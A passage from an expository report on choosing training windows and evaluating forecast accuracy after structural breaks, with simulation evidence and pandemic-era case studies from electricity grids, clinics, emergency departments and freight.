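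$$\frac{\text{MSFE}}{\sigma^2} \approx 1.015 + 0.522\,d^2$$

At d = 0.25, averaging gives 1.048, better than post-break data alone (1.083), the full history (1.059) and the best single window (1.056). At d = 1, it gives 1.537, better than the full history (1.799) but far worse than post-break data alone (1.083). Averaging avoids the worst result, but it still gives the old months 72% of the total weight, so a large shift leaves a large bias.

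Those figures for post-break data assume that the planner knows the date of the break. Pesaran and Pick tested forecasts with an estimated date in 10,000 simulated series of 100 observations, with the break 5, 10 or 20 observations before the end. For shifts of 0.1 to 0.75 standard deviations, using only post-break data gave a higher MSFE than averaging, by 0.11 to 0.16 times the noise variance. It gave a lower MSFE only at a shift of one standard deviation. With a known date and ten post-break observations, it would have done so from a shift of a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

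Whether exponential weights do better or worse than averaging depends on γ. With ten new observations and a shift of one standard deviation, a γ of 0.95 reduced the MSFE by 0.16 relative to averaging, while a γ of 0.99 increased it by 0.20. With a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, 0.95 did slightly worse than averaging and 0.99 slightly better, both by less than 0.01.

In real data, the differences can be tiny. Pesaran and Pick forecast weekly returns on 20 stock-index futures. Averaging and a plain expanding window each reduced the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE, the square root of the MSFE) by about 3% compared with using only post-break data. Stock returns are mostly noise, so the choice of window can improve the forecasts only a little.

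### Gradual change

Inoue and colleagues compared their rule with the others on 22 simulated processes, including sudden shifts and slow drifts. They reported RMSFE as a ratio to the RMSFE from using the full history. Because RMSFE is the square root of MSFE, a ratio of 0.5 means the MSFE was three-quarters lower.

When the mean rose steadily through 100 observations, their rule gave a ratio of 0.588. Cross-validation was close at 0.599, while post-break data gave 0.663 and averaging gave 0.698. With 200 observations, the gap between their rule and cross-validation widened: their rule's ratio was 0.553 and cross-validation's was 0.590.

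When a sudden shift of about 2.3 standard deviations left 25 of the 100 observations after the break, using only post-break data did best, at 0.515. The new rule came second at 0.596, followed by cross-validation at 0.625 and averaging at 0.727. The new rule was at a disadvantage because its shortest permitted window at this sample size is 32 observations, which must include at least seven from before the break. With 200 observations, the shortest window is about as long as the post-break period, and the new rule did almost as well as post-break data, at 0.508 and 0.504 respectively.

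For the steadily rising mean, forecasting directly from one regression with drifting coefficients did better than any window rule, with a ratio of 0.535. But in another simulation, where the series' dependence on its own past declined gradually, the same method had about twice the full history's error when forecasting two periods ahead, while the window rule of Inoue and colleagues had a ratio of about 0.8.

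### Very few observations after the break

In the summer of 2020, most demand series had only a few months of pandemic data, barely enough to fit a model and too little to rely on alone. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest a training window with at least two to three observations for each unknown parameter. A model with a separate mean for each calendar month has 12 parameters, so it would need 24 to 36 months of data. After a break in March 2020, a forecaster would have to wait until at least February 2022 to have that much post-break data.

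In *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, Hännikäinen (2016) used simulations to compare an expanding window with fixed-length windows of 20 and 40 observations, two kinds of exponential weighting, and averaging over windows. The break came at the first forecast origin, after 50, 100 or 150 observations, and each method then made ten successive forecasts one period ahead. The model predicted each value from the one before it. Hännikäinen chose noise and data revisions similar in size to those of American output and inflation.

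The expanding window was the most accurate method in about half of the 216 comparisons. In one experiment, the mean rose by half, or about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the noise. With 100 observations before the break, every alternative had an RMSFE 0.5% to 8.4% higher than the expanding window's. A 20-observation window consists mostly of pre-break data for the first ten periods after a break, so it loses precision without removing much of the bias. The model also starts each forecast from the latest value, which already reflects the new level.

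But in the same setting, every alternative beat the expanding window by 5% to 10% when the series came to depend much more on its own past, which also tripled its mean. Hännikäinen advises against giving this result much weight, because such huge changes in the mean are unlikely in practice. That was reasonable for macroeconomic series before 2020, but not for demand during the pandemic, when RSV admissions in Poland fell by more than 97% in one season and visitor arrivals to Australia nearly stopped. Hännikäinen's general advice to keep the full history therefore applies to products with modest shifts, while the simulation with the tripled mean is the better guide for products whose demand collapsed or multiplied.

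The expanding window's advantage also faded quickly. When Hännikäinen extended the test from 10 forecasts to 20, averaging and slow exponential weighting beat the expanding window in most comparisons.

Inoue and colleagues also simulated breaks with only five observations after them. In one case, where the series became less dependent on its own past, the RMSFE relative to ignoring the break was 0.903 for averaging, 0.917 for their own rule, 0.937 for cross-validation and 1.059 for using only data after the estimated break date. The search for that date excluded the last 15 of the 100 observations, so any date it found was wrong. For forecasts two periods ahead, the ratio for post-break data rose to 1.229, while the ratio for averaging stayed below 1.

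Hännikäinen found similar results with real data. For American inflation in the ten quarters after its sharp fall in early 1982, the alternatives had errors 7.5% to 52.9% larger than the expanding window's. For economic growth from late 2008, the differences were smaller, and averaging was sometimes slightly better.

Hännikäinen also modelled the change in inflation instead of its level, which reduced the expanding window's error by 7% to 19%. None of the other windows had improved the original model. Soon after a break, a planner may therefore gain more from a model that adapts to the latest level than from a different training window.

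### Is the break large enough to matter?

Boot and Pick (2020), in *Does Modeling a Structural Break Improve Forecast Accuracy?*, test whether a break was large enough that using only post-break data gives more accurate forecasts than using the full history. This is more useful to a forecaster than an ordinary structural break test, which checks whether there was any change.

In the simplest case, the planner estimates a single mean and knows the break date. An ordinary test at the 5% level rejects "no change" if the estimated shift is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. But dropping the pre-break data helps only if the true shift is larger than one standard error. A stricter test therefore uses a shift of exactly one standard error as its null hypothesis, and an estimate must be more than about 2.65 standard errors from zero to count as evidence that the break matters. With 96 months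 of data before the break and 12 after, the ordinary test needs an estimated shift of 0.60 standard deviations and the stricter test needs 0.81.

When the break date is unknown, Boot and Pick take the largest test statistic over the possible dates and raise the critical value to allow for the search. They show that the test remains close to optimal even when the date cannot be determined from the data. In a large set of macroeconomic series, they find far fewer breaks that matter for forecasting than ordinary tests had suggested.

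Keeping all the old data whenever the test fails to reject is still risky. Suppose the true shift is 0.6 standard deviations. With 12 new months, the test would detect that the break matters only about one time in four. In the other cases, a planner who used the full history would have an expected MSFE of about 1.29 instead of 1.08. Boot and Pick also consider combining the two forecasts, giving more weight to post-break data as the evidence for a relevant break grows.

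### Inflation before and after the early 2020s

Economists have tested window rules on inflation more than on most series. Inoue and colleagues forecast American output growth and inflation from 1984 to 2014, and compared their rule with a fixed window of 40 quarters. For growth one quarter ahead, their rule often reduced the RMSFE, by 1.3% to 7.7%. For inflation, it rarely helped at short horizons. This may be because the coefficients in the inflation models were stable, as tests showed little sign of change.

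The rule proposed by Inoue and colleagues also did worse during the recession of 2007 to 2009, which they attribute to an outlier. The rule is designed for gradual change, not for outliers, and the spring of 2020 produced many of them.

Hall, Tavlas and co-authors (2025) also found little gain from varying the window in quiet periods, when a series stayed either stationary (returning to a stable mean) or non-stationary (wandering without one). After the shocks of the early 2020s, however, they found a renewed case for fixed-length windows, known as rolling windows.

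This seems to conflict with Hännikäinen's results for 1982, when short windows did badly, but timing may explain part of the difference. Hännikäinen looked at the first ten quarters after a break, when a short window still contained a lot of pre-break data. The expanding window's lead had shrunk by the twentieth quarter. By 2025, forecasters had several years of data from after the first shock. Inflation had also risen and fallen by then, so a single break describes the period poorly.

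### From economic series to product demand

Nearly all of this evidence comes from economic and financial series, or from simulations made to resemble them. The models usually have two or three coefficients and no seasonal pattern, and they forecast one period ahead. A manufacturer may need forecasts for each of the next six months from a model with a dozen seasonal effects. Such a model needs more data, so the manufacturer has to wait longer after a break for enough post-break data than an economist forecasting inflation does.

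The effect of break size should carry over to product sales because it comes from the same trade-off between bias and estimation error. If a product's average sales moved by a small fraction of their normal monthly variation, the planner has little reason to discard the pre-break data, and averaging over windows is a precaution that should lose little accuracy. If sales doubled and stayed there for a year, post-break data give a better estimate of the new level. The exact thresholds will not carry over, so a company would have to check them by testing the rules on its own sales.

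Companies with many products may be able to date a break more easily than forecasters of a single economic series. A break of half a standard deviation is hard to date in one product, but if many of a company's 300 products shift in the same month, their combined sales can show the date clearly. The simulations suggest that this is valuable, since knowing the date made post-break data the better choice at much smaller shifts. The planner still doesn't know how far each product moved, and some of the 300 may not have moved at all.

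## How rolling-origin evaluation reveals a break

A company can test a window rule on its own sales by going back to past dates and forecasting again with only the data it had then. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, describes the resulting errors as pseudo-out-of-sample, since the forecaster imitates real forecasts for months whose outcomes are already known. Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the exercise from many successive dates:

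1. Pick a forecast origin, such as December 2018, and hide all later data.
2. Fit the model to the training window that ends at the origin.
3. Forecast demand at the chosen horizon.
4. Compare the forecast with actual demand, and record the error together with its origin and the month it refers to.
5. Move the origin forward by one month and repeat until the data run out.

The training window can expand or keep a fixed length. Each forecast must exclude later knowledge as well as later data. For example, a planner recreating a forecast from April 2020 can't add a step variable for a shift that nobody had yet confirmed, or delete months that only later turned out to be outliers.

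Tashman (2000), in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, separates updating from recalibration. Updating gives the model the latest sales but keeps the old coefficients, while recalibration re-estimates the coefficients at each origin. The choice between them may matter little in stable conditions. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, compared retraining schedules for ten models on two large sets of retail sales. For most models, fitting only once raised the error by less than 5% over a year of forecasts. Zanotti attributes this to the stable demand in both data sets, so the result doesn't show that a planner could skip refitting after a break.

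### A fall from 100 to 70

Suppose demand is exactly 100 units a month for 24 months and then 70 from month 25 onwards. A planner forecasts one month ahead, using either the mean of all past months or the mean of the last 12.

| Origin (month) | Forecast from all history | Error | Forecast from last 12 months | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 94 | 24 | 85 | 15 |
| 36 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 0 |
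| 48 | 85 | 15 | 70 | 0 |

At origin 24 both forecasts are 30 units too high, because neither window contains any month at the new level. The 12-month window then drops one old month at each step, so its error shrinks by 2.5 units a month and reaches zero at origin 36. The expanding window keeps every old month, so its error at origin t is 720/t. That error halves only when the history doubles in length, and at origin 96, six years after the fall, it is still 7.5 units.

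Across all origins from 12 to 48, the mean absolute error is 14.1 for the full history and 5.3 for the 12-month window. These averages rank the methods correctly for this period, but they don't show that both methods were perfect at 12 origins, both failed equally at one, and only the short window was right at 13. They also depend on when the evaluation stops. If it ends at origin 26, two months after the fall, the averages are 5.8 and 5.5, and the choice of window hardly seems to matter.

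Averages of signed errors can hide even more. Rossi gives the example of a forecast that always equals a country's average growth. This forecast is too low in expansions and too high in recessions, but the errors can cancel and make it look unbiased. A plot of the errors in date order would show the long runs above and below zero.

Real demand is noisy, so a planner can't conclude much from a single origin. If the standard deviation of the noise is 10, a bias of 24 is hard to distinguish from one of 15 in any one month. Averaging the errors over blocks of perhaps six origins, or over many similar products at the same origin, makes the pattern clearer while still showing when the bias changes.

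With a longer horizon, the large errors start at an earlier origin. At origins 19 to 24, a planner who forecasts six months ahead is forecasting months after the fall using only data from before it. All six forecasts miss by 30, whichever window is used. Step 4 records both the origin and the month being forecast because accuracy seems to collapse at month 19, before anything had changed, when plotted by origin, but at month 25 when plotted by the month being forecast.

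### What a single split can miss

Many evaluations use only one origin. According to *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation* (Bergmeir and Benítez, 2012), traditional forecasters commonly reserve the end of each series for testing and fit the model to the rest, which does not make full use of the data.

A break creates a worse problem, because the result then depends on where the split falls. If the planner in the example trains on months 1 to 24 and tests on months 25 to 48, both methods forecast 100 throughout and miss by 30 every month, so the window appears to make no difference. If the split comes after month 36, the short window has an error of 0 and the other method an error of 20, so the short window looks far better. If the planner trains on the first 12 months and tests on the next 12, both methods forecast perfectly. Each result is correct for its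 own origin but is a poor guide to the results at other origins.

### A grid of origins and windows

To measure the effect of window length, a planner can forecast from every origin with every window and put the errors in a grid. For the same series, the errors are:

| Origin (month) | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | All history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 0 | 15 | 22.5 | 24 |
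| 36 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The forecasts in each row are for the same month and differ only in their window, so comparing them shows the effect of window length. Each column keeps the same window rule as the time since the break increases.

Comparing cells that differ in both row and column can lead to false conclusions. The 12-month window at origin 24 has an error of 30, and the full 48 months at origin 48 have an error of 15. Someone with only those two results might conclude that quadrupling the history halves the error, but at origin 48 the 12-month window has no error. Someone could just as easily conclude that more data makes the forecast worse. At origin 23 the full history gives a perfect forecast for month 24, and one month later it misses by 30, but the added month of data did not cause the miss. The GSK vaccine comparison has the same problem because it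 uses a single split for each period.

The grid works only if everything except the window stays the same along a row, including the model, horizon and set of products. The first origin must come late enough for earlier data to fill the longest window. If a product launched in 2019 has a 12-month score but no 60-month score, the planner should leave it out when comparing the two, or the columns will cover different products. The test months should cover whole years where possible. Zanotti made each test period a full year so that the results would not depend on one season.

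Motamedi, Dawson and colleagues (2021), in *Demand Forecasting for Platelet Usage*, used this design on real demand before the pandemic. They forecast the daily use of platelets, a blood product that lasts only days, at four hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario. They trained five kinds of model on two-year and eight-year windows and scored all of them on 2018, so differences between the windows can't come from one having an easier test year. The longer window made little difference to a regression and a neural network that also used clinical data, such as the number of patients with abnormal test results.

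### Separating a bad model from a harder series

Rolling origins can help separate these two causes of larger errors, as the earlier example of flour and party candles shows. The break raised only the average for flour, from 100 to 130, and only the standard deviation for candles, from 10 to about 32.

Suppose the planner makes three forecasts for each product from an origin 12 months after the break: the old forecast of 100, the mean of the 12 post-break months, and the naïve forecast. The table gives their expected squared errors. For comparison, the last row gives the error of a 12-month mean before the break.

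| Forecast | Flour | Candles |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, not refitted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Refitted on 12 post-break months | 108 | 1,083 |
| Naïve | 200 | 2,000 |
| 12-month mean before the break | 108 | 108 |

Refitting removes nearly all the extra error for flour, so that error came from the old model. For candles it removes none, and the naïve forecast's error has risen from 200 before the break to 2,000, so candle sales themselves have become harder to forecast with these methods.

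The last row matters because a refitted model has less data than the old one. If the planner compared a model fitted to 12 post-break months with one fitted to eight pre-break years, some of the difference would be estimation error. Giving both the same amount of data removes most of that problem. This doesn't work when the post-break record is too short to fit the model.

A test for structural breaks can't replace these comparisons because, as Rossi shows, a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change. Suppose an ice-cream seller uses a forecast that ignores temperature. In a summer of erratic weather, the forecast's errors will grow even though sales respond to temperature as before. If sales become more sensitive to temperature while their other noise falls, the two changes may offset each other and leave the error the same. Rossi therefore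 recommends evaluating forecast accuracy directly, with measures that can vary over time.

### Testing whether accuracy has changed

With noisy data, a planner may want to know whether a difference between two forecasts is larger than chance would produce. The Diebold–Mariano test takes the difference between their losses at each origin, usually the squared errors, and divides the average difference by its standard error:

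$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\text{s.e.}(\bar d)}$$

With many origins, a value beyond about ±2 is evidence that one method is more accurate on average.

A short, large shock can make this test miss a real difference in accuracy. If one of T origins has a very large loss difference D and the rest are close to zero, the average and its standard error are both about D/T. The statistic therefore approaches 1 in absolute value however large D becomes. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove a general version of this result and find the effect in estimates of American GDP. They compared professional forecasters with a naïve estimate of no growth. From 2000 to 2019, the professionals' root mean squared error was 22% of the naïve one, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −7.27. Adding the first three quarters of 2020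 increased the professionals' advantage, lowering the ratio to 16%, but the statistic shrank to −1.92 and was no longer significant.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that gradual or lasting changes in the average loss difference make the test too cautious and can reduce its power to detect a real difference.

Giacomini and Rossi designed the fluctuation test for such cases in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments* (2010). The forecaster calculates a similar statistic over a moving block of origins and takes its largest absolute value. Because the test searches many blocks, its threshold is higher, about 3.01 when each block holds 30% of the origins. Shorter blocks can pick up briefer changes but produce too many false alarms, while longer ones dilute the change. In *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons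 in the Presence of Instabilities* (2015), Martins and Perron suggest applying ordinary structural-break tests to the loss differences instead.

The number of origins after the break largely determines what these tests can detect. Iacone and colleagues simulated 80 origins with two equally good forecasters, then made one forecaster's information noisier. When the noise variance quadrupled for the last 20 origins, the fluctuation test detected a difference 88% of the time and the Diebold–Mariano test 55%. When it only doubled, the detection rates were 25% and 16%. When it quadrupled at the last origin alone, the rates were 3% and 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

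For changes as brief as that, Iacone and colleagues recommend two other methods. If the date of the change is known, the forecaster can use the S test, which checks whether the loss difference on that date was extreme compared with those in the stable period. It detected the quadrupled noise at a single origin 43% of the time. If the date is unknown, the forecaster can compare the largest squared difference in a recent monitoring period with the largest one before it, which detected the change 34% of the time. Both methods can flag an unusual month but cannot show whether the change will last.

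Iacone and colleagues also advise leaving short periods of extreme instability out of the pooled comparison. That is sensible for judging which method is better in ordinary months. A company that wants to know how much forecast accuracy it lost in the pandemic should report those months separately, since they may contain most of the loss.

### Forecast breakdowns

The tests above compare two forecasts. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, test one model against its own past performance. At each origin they calculate the surprise loss, which is the loss on the new forecast minus the average loss on the training data. If the surprise losses average well above zero, the model has broken down.

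The result depends on how the training window moves. Suppose the demand that falls from 100 to 70 also has noise with a standard deviation of 10. At origin 24, the squared error averages about 100 on the training data and is expected to be about 1,000 for the next forecast, so the surprise loss is about 900. By origin 48, the full history is half old months and half new ones. Its mean of 85 is 15 away from the underlying demand in every training month and in the next month, so the surprise loss is close to zero even though the forecast is still badly biased. The 12-month window reaches the same half-and-half mix, and a surprise loss close to zero, at origin 30.

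A planner who wants to compare accuracy before and after a known date should therefore fit the model once, on pre-break data. Giacomini and Rossi call this the fixed scheme. Under it, the surprise loss in the example stays near 900 in every month after the fall. Refitting on an expanding or fixed-length window instead mimics a forecaster who adapts, and the test then measures whether forecast errors are still in line with training errors.

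A positive result does not identify the cause. Giacomini and Rossi show that it can come from a change in the model's parameters, a rise in the noise variance, or overfitting, which makes any model fit its training data better than new data. For a regression with k coefficients and m training observations, overfitting alone adds about

$$\frac{2k\sigma^2}{m}$$

to the average surprise loss. If a planner estimates 12 monthly means from a 24-month window, this equals the whole noise variance, so the model could appear to have broken down when nothing had changed. Giacomini and Rossi provide a correction that subtracts this amount.

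Their simulations gave reliable results with at least 100 observations in the training sample and 100 in the test sample. With 50 training observations, the uncorrected test rejected too often. One hundred observations span nearly two years of weekly data but more than eight years of monthly data, so the test would have been of little use for monthly sales in 2021. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, point out that common procedures put so much weight on avoiding false alarms that they have little power to detect breakdowns in small samples. They propose setting the threshold according to how serious it would be to miss a break. A hospital that could run out of beds might reasonably accept more false alarms than a shop that could run out of candles.

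### Scales, settings and overlapping forecasts

Even a well-designed grid can mislead if it uses RMSSE, because the measure's scale comes from the training data and so changes from cell to cell. Suppose sales usually changed by 10 units from month to month before the pandemic and by 30 during its first 12 months. A window covering only those 12 months has a scale of 30, while a 60-month window that also includes 48 pre-pandemic months has a scale of about 16. If both windows produce forecasts that miss by 15, their scores are 0.50 and 0.93, so the short window looks almost twice as good even though the forecasts are equally accurate. The planner can avoid this by calculating one scale for each product from a fixed period and using it in every cell.

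A less visible problem is that refitting a model at each origin does not necessarily change its settings. Most models have some that the planner chooses in advance, such as the decay rate γ in exponential smoothing or the number of trees in a random forest. Suppose the planner chose a γ of 0.95 during the stable months of the example. After the fall from 100 to 70, the forecast error is 30γ^k after k months, so a year later it is still about 16. With a γ of 0.7, it would be about 0.4. An evaluation that keeps γ at 0.95 throughout would measure the harm from an old setting, which the planner might mistake for harm from old data.

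Choosing settings after looking at the whole record creates the opposite bias. A planner who has seen all 48 months knows that a short window works best after month 24, but nobody could have known that at origin 24. Picking the best column of the grid afterwards and reporting its error as achievable creates the same bias. In a fair test, the forecaster chooses the settings again at each origin, or at least every few months, using only earlier data. This takes a lot of computing, and many studies avoid it. Zanotti did not retune the models when retraining them, and took the main settings from successful entries in the forecasting competitions that had supplied the data.

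Finally, a large number of origins can overstate the amount of evidence. If a planner forecasts six months ahead every month, one lasting shift in June causes six large errors, one for each origin from December to May. A 52-week test period with a 13-week horizon has 40 weekly origins but only four forecast periods that do not overlap. The standard error in a Diebold–Mariano test must allow for the correlation between neighbouring errors, which is hard to estimate with few post-break origins.

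The evidence from different products also overlaps. A company with 300 products and one break in March 2020 has 300 records of how demand responded to the same event. These records may be enough to show which window would have worked best after that break, but they are much weaker evidence that the same window would work best after the next one.

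## Accuracy before and after the pandemic began

Forecasters usually measure how much accuracy they lost in 2020 by comparing that year's errors with those of an earlier year. If an operator's forecasts missed demand by 2.3% on average in April 2019 and by 2.8% in April 2020, the apparent loss is half a percentage point. That estimate is fair only if the two months would have been equally hard to forecast without the pandemic. The result also depends on whether the forecasters kept their models unchanged, refitted them or corrected the forecasts by hand.

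### American grid operators

Grid operators forecast each hour's electricity demand a day ahead to schedule enough generation. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares these forecasts with metered demand in the seven American wholesale markets from 1 March to 15 July in both 2019 and 2020. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for three of those months.

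| Market | April 2019 | April 2020 | May 2019 | May 2020 | Early July 2019 | Early July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Midcontinent | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| New England | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| New York | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| PJM (mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest) | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
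| Southwest Power Pool | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Texas | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Average | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The average forecast error was about 20% higher in April 2020 than a year earlier, and about 30% higher in May. By June the error was level with the previous year's, and in early July the 2020 forecasts were slightly more accurate. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the overall effect was limited.

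The effect also varied by region. California accounts for more than half of the rise in the May average, while New York's forecasts were more accurate in 2020 in every month. New England's July error fell by a percentage point, which is unlikely to be due to the pandemic. Only three of the rises in April and May exceeded one point, two of them in California, so many of the others could be ordinary year-to-year variation.

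Agdas and Barooah (2020), in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on the U.S. Electricity Demand and Supply*, seem to contradict the California figures. Using federal data up to the end of May, they found that the state's mean forecast error was considerably smaller in 2020 than in 2019. But they averaged the signed hourly errors over each day, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. They also found much smaller errors in 2018 than in 2019, concluded that 2019 was an outlier, and left California out of the rest of their analysis of forecast errors.

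A third comparison supports Ruan and colleagues. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) examined published forecasts for randomly selected days in April. California's were too high by 1.28% in 2019 and by 5.39% in 2020. These errors are also signed, so the disagreement probably isn't mainly due to positive and negative errors cancelling within the day. The odd 2019 figures in the federal data are a more likely reason. On balance, the evidence suggests that California's forecasts got worse.

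The two studies also disagree about New York, but in the opposite direction. Agdas and Barooah found larger hourly errors in the four weeks after the stay-at-home order than in the same weeks of 2019, while Ruan and colleagues found smaller ones in both March and April. Both found that New York's errors had fallen by May 2020, so they disagree mainly about how 2020 compares with 2019. To check whether the rise was part of a longer trend, Agdas and Barooah also compared the weeks after the order with January 2020, when errors were much smaller. In Florida, errors also rose after the order and had not fallen back by May.

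None of these figures measures how a model would have performed without manual adjustment. Chen and colleagues note that by April 2020 operators had been adjusting their forecasts by hand for weeks. A common adjustment was to treat every day as a weekend day, because lockdown weekdays resembled pre-pandemic Saturdays more closely than pre-pandemic weekdays. Chen and colleagues judged that this helped only a little.

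Forecast errors would probably have fallen by July even if nobody had changed a model, because demand itself was returning to normal. According to Ruan and colleagues, the Texas operator estimated that the pandemic had reduced weekly energy use by 4–5% in late April but by only about 1% after mid-June. New England's operator also found very little effect after mid-June. The recovery in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the operators' models had adapted to the new pattern.

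### Electricity in Germany, Spain and Portugal

A fall in demand can make a biased forecast look better. On the April days that Chen and colleagues selected, Germany's published forecasts were too low by 3.51% in 2019 and too high by 2.49% in 2020. The average error became smaller even though the forecasts had shifted by six percentage points relative to demand, more than California's had. Lopez Garcia (2025), whose data set *Load forecasting* covers Germany and Spain, notes that the German forecast errors do not average zero and removes this bias before analysing them.

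The Spanish part of that data set contains forecasts for every 15 minutes of 2019 and 2020 from an autoregressive model, a neural network and a combination of the two. López, Valero and Senabre (2025) used these data in *Impact of COVID-19 lockdown in short-term load forecasting* and found that accuracy fell significantly once the restrictions began. They also designed a method for detecting when a forecasting system is out of control, and a simple correction to its output during those periods.

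Caro and Juan (2022), in *Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting*, identify a change in the effect of holidays on demand as one source of error. They worked on a separate model for the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, with an average error of 1.5%. In previous years, the 1 May holiday had reduced demand by about 25% compared with the same weekday in the weeks before and after. In 2020 it reduced demand by only 15%, because restrictions were already holding down demand on ordinary working days.

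Suppose demand was 100 on the neighbouring Fridays and 85 on 1 May. A model with the old holiday effect would forecast 75 for 1 May, about 12% too low, even though it had the right level for ordinary days. These holiday forecasts were too low, unlike most lockdown forecasts, which were too high.

Training on recent data alone would not have solved this. The model has more than 5,000 parameters for holidays, because the effect differs by holiday, hour and day of the week, and a few months of lockdown data are not enough to estimate them. Caro and Juan kept the old estimates but scaled them down, and added eight variables for the lockdown and the reopening. These changes reduced the spread of the model's residuals, the errors that remain after fitting. The revised model therefore describes the lockdown better, but this is easier to achieve afterwards than forecasting demand better at the time.

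*In Search of Deep Learning Architectures for Load Forecasting* (Pelekis, Schoinas and colleagues, 2023) tested three types of neural network on Portugal's national demand. It trained the networks on data from 2009 to 2017, tuned them on 2018, and forecast 2019 one day ahead in 15-minute steps. The best N-BEATS network had a MAPE of 2.00%, the best LSTM 2.09% and the best TCN 2.24%. The study then trained on 2009 to 2018, tuned on 2019, and forecast 2020. Most of the networks did worse on average despite the extra year of training data, and errors rose most in spring and summer. The TCN lost the least accuracy.

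Each forecast used the latest seven or ten days of actual demand as input. The lockdown began on 17 March, so by the end of the month these inputs contained only lockdown days. The networks' parameters, however, were still fitted to data from the years before. Errors were high in both spring and summer, so recent inputs alone were not enough to correct the forecasts.

The comparison may slightly exaggerate the loss of accuracy, because Pelekis and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest error in 2019. This makes the 2019 results look better than a forecaster could have expected in advance. The errors of the six N-BEATS versions, for example, ranged from 2.00% to 2.32%. They suggest that the TCN held up better because it had fitted the pre-pandemic pattern less closely. That is plausible, but evidence from one country and one break is not enough to confirm it.

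### Clinics and emergency departments

In *Forecasting upper respiratory tract infection burden using high-dimensional time series data*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2023) forecast visits to Singapore's public clinics for colds and similar infections, one to eight weeks ahead. Each week, they added the latest figures and refitted their models on all their data since 2012. Even so, when restrictions and changes in behaviour reduced visits in early 2020, the forecasts were too high for about 15 weeks.

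The first eight weeks of errors in the eight-week forecasts were unavoidable because those forecasts were made before demand fell. But the one-week forecasts were also too high for about 15 weeks, so the long horizon doesn't fully explain the errors. By then, the training window held more than 400 weeks from before the pandemic and about 15 from after it began. Refitting on such a mixture changes a model's coefficients very little. Models trained on a shorter window might have adapted faster, but Lim and colleagues did not try one, and it would have left less data for estimating models with more than 280 possible predictors.

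The least accurate model at eight weeks had an average percentage error below 15% in 2018–2019 and above 40% in 2020–2022. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was more accurate, with an error of about 8–10% in 2018–2019 and 20–30% over the whole test period from 2018 to 2022. Because the whole period includes the two pre-pandemic years, the error in 2020–2022 alone must have been higher.

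The ranking of the methods also changed. In 2018–2019 the naïve forecast was not the best at any horizon, but over the whole period it was the best at one to three weeks. This fits the theory that a forecast based only on the last observation recovers fastest from a shift. A clinic that had chosen its model on the 2018–2019 results would have picked one that lost more accuracy in 2020.

*Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* leaves out March 2020 to December 2021, the worst of the pandemic. The researchers trained their models on visits from December 2015 to February 2018 and used the following year to choose settings. They tested the models on the year to February 2020 and again on 2022, without refitting. The table shows the results for their preferred model, a random forest that uses the calendar and the numbers of residents and tourists.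 The first measure, SMAPE, resembles MAPE but divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual figure. The second is the root mean squared error (RMSE), in patients per shift.

| Shift | SMAPE, 2019–20 | SMAPE, 2022 | RMSE, 2019–20 | RMSE, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 9.0% | 14.9% | 18.3 | 32.6 |
| Afternoon | 10.3% | 15.8% | 15.0 | 24.2 |
| Night | 12.1% | 15.3% | 11.1 | 13.6 |

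The researchers write that accuracy worsened considerably on every shift except the night shift. In their figures, it also worsened at night, though by less: the night SMAPE rose by about a quarter, and it rose with all four sets of input variables they tried. For the preferred model, the increase is more than four times the standard deviation they report for its 2022 figure. Accuracy also fell for all three age groups. For patients aged 75 and over, the error rose from 14.2% to 19.9%.

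Some of this loss would probably have happened without a pandemic. The training data were one to two years old in the first test and nearly four to nearly five years old in 2022. Visits had been growing with the population, and a random forest cannot follow growth far beyond its training data because its forecasts are averages of past outcomes. Testing an equally old model on a pre-pandemic year would have shown how much accuracy it loses through age alone, but the record starts too late for that. The result supports the researchers' advice to retrain but does not show whether the new training data should include the older years.

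### Freight, consumer goods and tourism

Railway freight is a rare case in which researchers could distinguish forecast errors caused by missing information from those caused by a changed relationship between variables. *Econometric Analysis of Pandemic Disruption and Recovery Trajectory* (2024) models monthly American intermodal freight, mostly containers, using consumer spending as an explanatory variable. The model's average error was 2.75% one month ahead and 4.20% twelve months ahead. In 2020, actual freight fell as much as 15% below a projection that assumed spending would continue on its earlier path. Freight caught up by July and then rose above the projection.

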